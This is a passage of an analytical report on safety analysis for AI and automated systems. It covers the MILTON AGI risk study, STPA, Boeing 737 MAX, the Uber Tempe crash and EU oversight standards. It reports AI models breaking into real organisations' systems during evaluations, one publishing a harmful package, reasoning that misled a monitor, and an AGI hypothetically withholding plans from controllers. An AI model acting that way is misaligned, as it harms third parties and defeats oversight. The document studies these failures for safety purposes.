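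Another part of the article suggests that such a plan might target human drivers. MILTON could decide that they are the main obstacle to safer roads and try to get rid of them, for example by influencing insurers to raise their premiums. If controllers saw the plan, they could veto it. Otherwise they would see only higher premiums and angry motorists, and might take months to connect either with MILTON.

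McLean and colleagues allow that the plans might fail to arrive either because of a fault or because MILTON withholds them. An engineer could deal with a fault by adding a second channel. Withholding is harder to deal with, since the controllers would need a way to check MILTON's reports without relying on MILTON. The researchers leave the design of such controls to later work.

Another problem arises when the link works, so breaking the link cannot reveal it. In the analysis, the controllers are supposed to compare MILTON's behaviour with regulations and ethics as well as with its programming. Yet the imagined team has no lawyer, ethicist or HFE specialist, although several of the analysis's authors had argued in print that AGI needs all three. Perhaps they were making a realistic guess about how a government would staff the control room. An illegal plan could then arrive on time and in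 full, and still go ahead because no programmer noticed that it was illegal.

### Reading the 363 risks

Breaking the links produced 363 risks, 141 from the task network and 222 from the social network. The categories overlap because one missing item can make the roads both less safe and less efficient.

| What the missing information would harm | From tasks | From agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
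| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Human control of MILTON | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Risks of MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 73 public relations risks are the most interesting result. If people hear too little about how MILTON is performing, they may stop trusting it and could have it removed. McLean and colleagues say that earlier research on AGI risk had not identified this risk. It came up because they had given the AGI a specific job that included answering complaints. Someone thinking about AGI in general would be much more likely to list the 21 ways it might escape human control.

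The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous MILTON would be. The researchers did not estimate the likelihood or severity of any risk, and one escape from human control could easily matter more than all 132 losses of efficiency. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divided the system. If they had included twice as many types of driver in the social network, they would have found more risks even though the roads were the same.

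The paper presents harm to learning as a core finding, because missing data would stop MILTON, the road system or both from improving. Its three counts for this harm add up to all 141 task risks and 221 of the 222 agent risks. A category that covers nearly every risk does not help a designer choose what to fix. The finding also follows almost automatically from a method that works by removing information.

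The agent results are harder to check because the article's description of the social network doesn't match the number of links it reports. According to the article, the network contained only MILTON's links with other agents. With 33 agents there could be at most 64 of these, 32 in each direction, but the article reports 546. The published examples of agent risks all involve MILTON, so the analysts probably broke only MILTON's links and used the rest for the network statistics. If so, they would have missed any problems that start between other agents, such as the police and drivers. The authors acknowledge this gap.

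The statistics led the researchers to one danger without their having to break anything in the network. MILTON had no direct link to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and would have to reach them through phone apps and the media, which were among the best-connected agents in the network. The researchers worried that MILTON might use those channels, even when they were working properly, to spread misinformation and manipulate people.

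### A combat aircraft with goals of its own

The group's work on aircraft began with a different method, Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) applied it to an imagined system of uncrewed combat aircraft based on AGI. In this method, analysts suppose that nodes in the abstraction hierarchy fail, whereas in the broken-links method they cut the connections between nodes. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) described a version that used three methods together. The 2024 journal article by Salmon and colleagues reports results from broken nodes and broken links.

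That article sorts the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to conventional safety management. Existing defence design processes can handle most of the performance risks. The researchers want new controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system to handle the rest.

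In 2022 Salmon and colleagues had already concluded that the worst risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of other values, or that became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance. The MILTON results are much more about ordinary performance, and I suspect the method explains part of the difference. An abstraction hierarchy includes a system's purposes and values, so an analyst who breaks nodes has to consider what happens when a value is not upheld, while one who breaks links considers what happens when a message is lost.

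The five categories help show who should work on what. Defence engineers can handle most of the performance risks with existing procedures, but they need military lawyers and ethicists to help decide which values an armed aircraft must never sacrifice for the success of its mission. The finding that super-intelligence is a new kind of risk deserves less weight, because the researchers began by imagining a machine that might become super-intelligent.

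### Four steps from losses to causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson's work on safety engineering and is the best established of these methods outside HFE. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. A controller, such as a person, a company or a computer, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, a representation of what the process is doing, and an error in it can lead to a dangerous command.

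*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) uses STPA to organise the many ways people might lose control of an AI system. It tries the scheme on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. The table follows that case through the four steps, and its last column is a judgement about who should take part.

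| Step | In the chat-monitoring case | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them | The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified | Ethicists and lawyers, along with people who could suffer the losses |
| Model the control structure | Human controllers check samples of the agent's work and can change its settings | Engineers for the equipment, lawyers for who has authority, HFE specialists for how people really do the work |
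| Identify unsafe control actions | Controllers take a faulty agent out of service too late | Engineers, HFE specialists and experienced operators |
| Explain how each unsafe action could come about | Controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples | HFE specialists for the human causes, computer scientists for the agent |

In the third step, analysts ask of every command what would happen if the controller failed to give it when it was needed, gave it when it wasn't, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it going for the wrong length of time. In the chat case, controllers might leave an inadequate agent running, introduce new errors by updating a good one, or act too late. They might also take the agent out of service and then bring it back, mistakenly believing that it is now safe.

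Ethicists and lawyers are needed most in the first step, because thorough work in later steps can't make up for a loss the first step leaves out. In the chat case, the only loss listed is the explosion. But the agent reads private conversations, and a false alarm could send intelligence officers after an innocent person. The analysts treat false alarms as something to keep within design limits. A privacy lawyer would probably have listed wrongful suspicion as a separate loss, and the analysts would then have had to look for its causes in every later step.

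Barrett and colleagues drew two main things from STPA. The first is a table of causes grouped by part of the control loop, including the controller's rules, the controller's beliefs, the process that contains the AI, and the channels for commands and feedback. The table includes legal and organisational causes beside technical ones. For example, regulators may have set no clear safety limits, or a company may depend on a system too heavily to switch it off. The second is an account of how controls can slowly weaken for years without an accident, for instance because managers take a quiet period as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, and checks whenever someone changes the system.

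They leave open whether any of this would work for AGI. If people could not control such a system at all, analysts would have no effective control structure to draw, though trying to draw one might, they note, persuade designers not to build the system. They also warn that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their study covers a simple loop with people in charge, and excludes groups of agents and systems that modify themselves.

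Even learning systems far short of AGI are difficult to analyse with STPA. In a conventional machine, engineers can usually match each step of STPA to parts they designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that analysts have to reinterpret the steps when a neural network has learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. It also counts writing safety requirements as a fifth step. Lawyers and regulators would be involved again at this step, since someone must turn a finding into a duty that binds a company.

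### Coding agents inside an AI company

The most detailed later use concerns coding agents, which companies already have. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed coding agents working inside a generic frontier AI developer, which they modelled from public documents by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the developer already had monitoring, human review and restricted access, and asked what could still go wrong.

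They applied three methods in parallel. In one, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a relative of STPA, they read the published safety policies as if they were plans for a system and found about 50 points where the policies looked incomplete or inconsistent. The documents described monitoring and access limits fairly fully but were much vaguer about who was in charge. Four control actions, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system, had no named owner. The policies named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The researchers stress that such people may well exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't tell.

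One of the hazards they identified with STPA itself was that an order to stop an agent could come too late, because a warning is slow to arrive or the company's procedure takes too long. They presented this around June 2026, a few months before OpenAI's run continued for hours after a person had acknowledged the alert. The prediction matches that incident well, but it was so general that the match is only weak evidence that STPA can foresee accidents.

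They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how normal variations in people's work can combine in systems where nothing has failed. Staff might grant a few exceptions to the access rules, drop alerts that never seem to find anything, and let the reviewers' workload grow. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the same pressures lie behind all of them, so the safeguards weaken together and no longer back each other up. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

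Testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems, which is a good reason to add people who study organisations. The study offers weaker evidence that the problems actually occur. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should go. They declined to rank their findings because they had no incident records or workload data. The analysis also assumes that everyone tries to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works around its monitors.

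Their choice of losses also repeats the problem of the chat case. They defined all six from the developer's point of view, including lost intellectual property and lost control of the company's code, to keep the boundary of the analysis clear. They acknowledged that this appears to understate the stakes for society. An ethicist might have accepted the boundary but would have wanted a second analysis for the people outside it.

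Other applications are smaller or more general. *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (2025) used STPA to plan tests of a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. The hazards it lists include bad output that nobody detects and users who rely on the system too much or too little. The Gradient Institute's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), commissioned by the Australian government, identifies six ways that groups of agents can fail. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives examples such as communication breakdowns that spread from one agent to the next. Someone who breaks MILTON's links one at a time could easily miss such a failure.

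Robot designers have a simpler way of bringing in other disciplines. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, which concerns a robot swarm for a public cloakroom, describes an earlier checklist by Hunt and Hauert for engineers to use before deploying any swarm. Two of its ten questions are about ethics and law, two about accountability and users, four about physical hazards and two about security. A checklist takes little effort and makes engineers consider the legal question, though answering it still requires legal knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that risk assessment at this level needs varied expertise, because the remedies may lie in data, models, company procedures or professional training.

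### How far to trust an imagined system

Nobody outside the research team checked the MILTON networks or the risks. The team admits this, and replies that no experts on an AGI road manager exist because nobody is developing one. That excuses only part of the omission, because much of MILTON's world is an ordinary road system. Police officers, insurers or traffic managers could have checked the links that concern them. A traffic lawyer could have checked the rest of the compliance risks, of which the team found only 11.

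Agreement within a team is also weak support because different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues, who make this point, regard such variation as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements visible so that others can challenge them. But this helps only if someone outside the team does challenge them, preferably someone from another profession.

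Broken-link analysis is limited more narrowly, because it considers only information that fails to arrive. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) considers information that arrives in a form that is hard to use. In its hypothetical example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, but the recommendation might keep changing or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the system or follow its advice without understanding it. A diagram like MILTON's would still show that link as intact. The method is meant to supplement conventional human factors and safety analysis, and a study of MILTON would have benefited from both.

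All these analyses take a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and argues that the effort it requires, rather than its value, limits its use. Language models can help. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios, though this may have skewed the ones they considered. Tools that combine STPA with a language model can also introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists unlogged model calls, results attributed to the wrong version of a model, and a tampered description that steers the whole analysis.

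The effort of the analysis matters more because the results go out of date. The MILTON study describes the system when first introduced. According to the study, MILTON is expected to keep learning and may need tighter connections in its information network as it does. Real systems can change more abruptly. When a company replaces the model behind a coding agent, the agent's behaviour may change overnight while the monitor is still tuned to the old model. A developer that releases new models every few months would have to repeat at least part of the analysis each time.

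None of these studies reports a developer changing an AI system because of the analysts' findings. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and that frontier AI companies did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. The companies may do more in private. Outside researchers can supply methods and a list of possible hazards, but only the companies have the records that would show which hazards are real. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor.

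## What accident investigations say about missing expertise

Accident investigators, unlike analysts of imagined systems, have a record of what people did. They can compare it with what the designers expected and look for whoever should have noticed the difference. If separating human factors, engineering and regulation causes harm, accident reports are a good place to look for evidence of it. The best documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and investigators then examined how Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the design.

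### One faulty sensor

The MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS began again five seconds later.

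The left sensor was wrong on both flights. It read about 20° higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes before they lost control. The false readings also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and made the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes.

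### What Boeing expected of pilots

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but does not regulate. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed the dangers of MCAS. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

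| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots will easily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | Several other warnings competed for the crews' attention |
| Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level |
| Pilots will immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement, and the Lion Air crew did not fully counter the last few |
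| Trained crews will follow the procedure they have memorised | Neither crew began the procedure at the first movement. The Ethiopian crew later cut power to the stabiliser, but apparently restored it shortly before the crash |

Boeing had tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore had one problem to solve instead of the several that the accident crews faced at once. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how much protection the design needed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots.

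A second inquiry found out where Boeing's estimate of reaction time came from. The FAA had asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the approval of the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a failure and three seconds to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated this as a fact about all pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move:

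0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to cope with that easily. It also reasoned that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would put the aircraft back in trim after each.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second part went back at least to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on an ordinary flight expect nothing to fail. The FAA's own studies of private pilots had recorded reaction times of many seconds and sometimes minutes, and a NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance allowed. Nobody had made the manufacturer reconcile its figure with this research.

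### How the approval process lost sight of the pilot

Boeing did not mark MCAS as needing extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed a human factors test for it. An FAA rule requires manufacturers to show that crews can safely use cockpit equipment, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by it. Its engineers did not regard the software as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds but did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical condition.

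The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the agency received information about the system in fragments, which went to disconnected groups. Because MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual, the FAA board that assesses pilot training lacked full information about it. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit inside Boeing with about 1,500 people, some of whom appeared to be under undue pressure. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Across the agency, the certification staff included "very few" human factors experts.

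This is strong evidence that the disciplines worked separately and that the separation mattered, but weaker evidence that expertise was missing. In 1996 an FAA human factors team warned that the variety of alerts after a major failure could hide the original fault. In 2002 the FAA and industry jointly concluded that manufacturers needed better ways to check how people respond to failures. The FAA had the knowledge, but its rules did not require anyone to apply it to MCAS. Adding a few specialists without the power to delay approval might only have produced another warning.

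A conventional engineering check could also have prevented the crashes. MCAS acted without comparing the two sensors, and nothing in the design limited how much damage a false reading could do. Boeing instructed its designers to remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots to deal with it, but with MCAS they relied on pilots first. A safety engineer who enforced those instructions could have had the design changed without knowing anything about reaction times, although human factors evidence would have made the case for the change much harder to dismiss.

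### Reform in law, and slower reform in staffing

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bars the FAA from approving a new or amended aircraft design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). The ban takes effect once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. The statute requires these assumptions to be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to take account of scientific consensus among human factors experts.

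This is an unusually direct way to give a discipline influence. A manufacturer that ignores human factors research now risks losing its approval, although Congress did not require manufacturers to hire human factors specialists. The weakness is that the law depends on a consensus, and in February 2021 the FAA was only starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

The Act has other human factors provisions, including an education programme, new research requirements and a centre of excellence on automation, for which the FAA planned to use an existing centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the Act orders extensive changes to how approval work is delegated and requires manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since reported that the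 FAA completed a preliminary review of its human factors rules and its assumptions about pilots. The FAA also proposed new requirements for safety assessments and made them final in August 2024.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association also had its human factors group study the recommendations that followed the crashes. The group's report, GAMA (2023), sorts them into twelve topics. One is "representative pilots", which concerns the difference between the people who test an aircraft and the people who fly it for a living.

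Staffing shows much less sign of change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA expand its human factors resources. Separately, the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, told the FAA to check regularly for gaps in the skills of its inspectors and engineers. That recommendation was still open in December 2025, when the GAO was awaiting a response from the FAA's aircraft certification service. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports that the FAA hired 60 safety engineers in the 2025 fiscal year and lost 91. It planned to hire 90 in 2026. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) puts its total aviation safety workforce at 7,477. These figures do not count human factors specialists separately, and their numbers may have grown. But an agency that is losing engineers overall will struggle to give its staff time to work on each new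 design.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
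| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensors detect her, and the software changes the label to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label becomes "other" again, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
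| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and counted on the operator to act in the meantime. But the warning to the operator sounded only after the delay, during which the car travelled almost 20 metres. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

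Like Boeing, Uber had made a person responsible for handling a failure and left very little time to do it. Boeing had at least estimated how long its pilots would need. Uber's operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone, although company rules prohibited using one while driving, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had removed the second employee from each test car in late 2017. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

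The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully when it usually works. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or safety manager. An HFE specialist could have warned that a lone operator with nothing to do would eventually stop paying attention, and could have opposed removing the second operator, though nobody can say whether managers would have listened.

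The Board criticised the regulators too. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before allowing tests on public roads. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but did not require or evaluate them. The Board recommended that the agency require these assessments and evaluate them.

Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators can attribute a crash to causes across a whole system, but criminal cases usually focus on a person who broke a rule. In this case that person was the operator, who had the least say over the design.

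### AI models in other people's systems

Nobody died in the third case, and the main account of it comes from Anthropic, which made the models involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reported a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

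All four incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

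Monitoring failed as well. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody stopped any of them. The earliest incident happened in January but was not discovered until August. Two of the first three victims had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

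Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

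In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had revised this view and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to do harm for the sake of the task. Its first explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One of its newer automated monitors has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

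Anthropic believes that a sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents. The set-up is therefore the easiest failure to correct, but the models' behaviour is more worrying in the long run, because someone will eventually make another configuration error. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

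Neither of the two organisations had taken responsibility for checking the environment, much as knowledge of MCAS had been lost between groups at the FAA. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to state what is off limits, and to have a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside those limits. Safety engineers can write such rules, and contract lawyers can make them binding. An alert achieves little unless someone acts on it, as in OpenAI's September incident, and Anthropic has found that staff reviewing its training environments sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms.

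Anthropic does not say which professions took part in planning the tests, so the incidents are evidence of poor coordination rather than of a missing discipline. The company has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to its staff and records. An outside investigator is more likely to ask why managers accepted a single layer of defence.

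### A strike without a published investigation

Public evidence about military uses of AI is much thinner. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a United Nations mission's count of 157 deaths and cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven targeting system had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that officials involved in an internal review listed over-reliance on AI, outdated images and staff cuts among the causes. The newsletter's headline goes further than those officials did. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

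In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the inquiry made public. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether an analyst had the time or authority to question the recommendation.

### The flights that landed

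The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain cut power to the stabiliser, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew flew on with manual trim, landed, and reported the warnings to an engineer. If the aircraft had not flown again with that fault, the flight would probably have led only to a maintenance record, and few people would have asked about human factors staff at the FAA.

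Investigators mostly study flights that crash, so it is hard to tell how often divided expertise leads to harm. The assumptions behind MCAS applied to every Boeing model, and most of those aircraft flew safely for decades. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, noted in his introductory letter that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. An approval process can therefore have serious gaps and still lead to very few accidents. Likewise, a company whose design team has a good mix of expertise and whose products have had no accidents may have been lucky.

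Hindsight also affects the conclusions. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement in approving MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They had good reasons, since an earlier examination might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other controls. But they already knew which of the aircraft's many systems had failed. Before any crash, FAA staff would have had to pick out MCAS from a very large number of documents.

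The review team itself had no maintenance specialist, so it could not answer the FAA's question about whether the design was suitable for maintenance.

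## What laws, standards and public commitments require

The FAA had evidence that pilots react more slowly than it assumed in its guidance, but no rule required Boeing to use that evidence. The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it names a finding from human factors research, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

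The Act mentions automation bias only in its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and systems that help run critical infrastructure. General-purpose models, the closest thing to AGI that the Act covers, come under a separate chapter with different duties.

### What providers design and deployers staff

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market a provider, and an organisation that uses it a deployer. Article 14 applies mostly to providers, who must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers build these measures in or specify them for deployers to carry out. Whoever oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its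 output correctly, overrule it and stop it.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from a German engineering association, includes "prevention of automation bias" among these aims. The Act itself only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of" this bias. A paragraph in a manual might satisfy that requirement, and experiments are needed to determine whether awareness helps people catch more errors.

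Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, check that the input data they control is suitable, and suspend use if a serious risk appears. Much of this is organisational ergonomics. When someone watches alerts on a night shift, the provider is responsible for the screen under Article 14, and the deployer is responsible under Article 26 for any rule that the person must wake a manager before acting.

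The weakness of this division is that the provider designs the interface without knowing how many people will be on duty, while the deployer hires the staff but can't redesign the interface. The instructions for use are supposed to connect the two. An HFE specialist would probably want the provider to watch the system at work in a few customers' offices before writing those instructions.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, the Act does not set how many people must check an output.

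Neither article names a profession, so a provider could comply without employing an HFE specialist as long as the result works. The Act leaves the definition of "works" to technical standards.

### How a legal phrase becomes a test

The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards.

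Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may comply in some other way, but must then show that it complies without the help of that presumption. Most companies will therefore treat the standard as if it were the law, and whoever writes it will decide much of what "effective" oversight means.

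The draft on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3. The left column of the table lists the Act's requirements, and the middle column lists matching headings from the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft. The right column gives a judgement about the evidence each clause would need.

| Requirement in the Act | Headings in the draft | What someone has to find out |
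|---|---|---|
| People can oversee the system effectively | Reaction timeframe; overload and conflict | How long a real operator takes to respond, and how many alerts one person can handle |
| Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | How often overseers accept an output that is wrong |
| Overseers interpret output correctly | Output interpretation support; training material | What overseers believe an output means |
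| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output | A separate clause for each | Whether anyone can still undo the action by the time an overseer objects |
| Overseers can stop the system safely | Safe state transition | Which states are safe, and for whom |

The reaction timeframe is the clearest example of a legal term becoming an engineering figure. Boeing used a figure of four seconds without any studies to support it. A provider that sets its own figure without studies could make the same mistake, with the backing of a harmonised standard. The draft also has a clause for cases where people cannot intervene in real time, and it sorts oversight measures into reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September 2026 involved responding to alerts.

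Testing for automation bias would go further than the Act, which mentions only awareness. A test could insert known errors into the system's output and count how many the overseers accept. The result would depend heavily on who took part, because engineers who had built the system would know where it tends to fail.

The draft standard on human oversight has been reorganised several times. Human oversight used to share prEN 18229-1 with logging and transparency. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) as interim guidance until the standards arrive, and the guideline still uses that number. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, shows the three subjects as separate parts. DIN published the oversight part on 7 August 2026 and took comments in Germany until 7 October. It was still a draft later in October,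 so nobody could rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out who writes these clauses. In July 2025 a civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards bodies did not have to disclose information about the people involved, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). At present, a reader of the draft cannot easily tell whether anyone with a background in human factors helped write the clause on automation bias.

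### Why the standards are late

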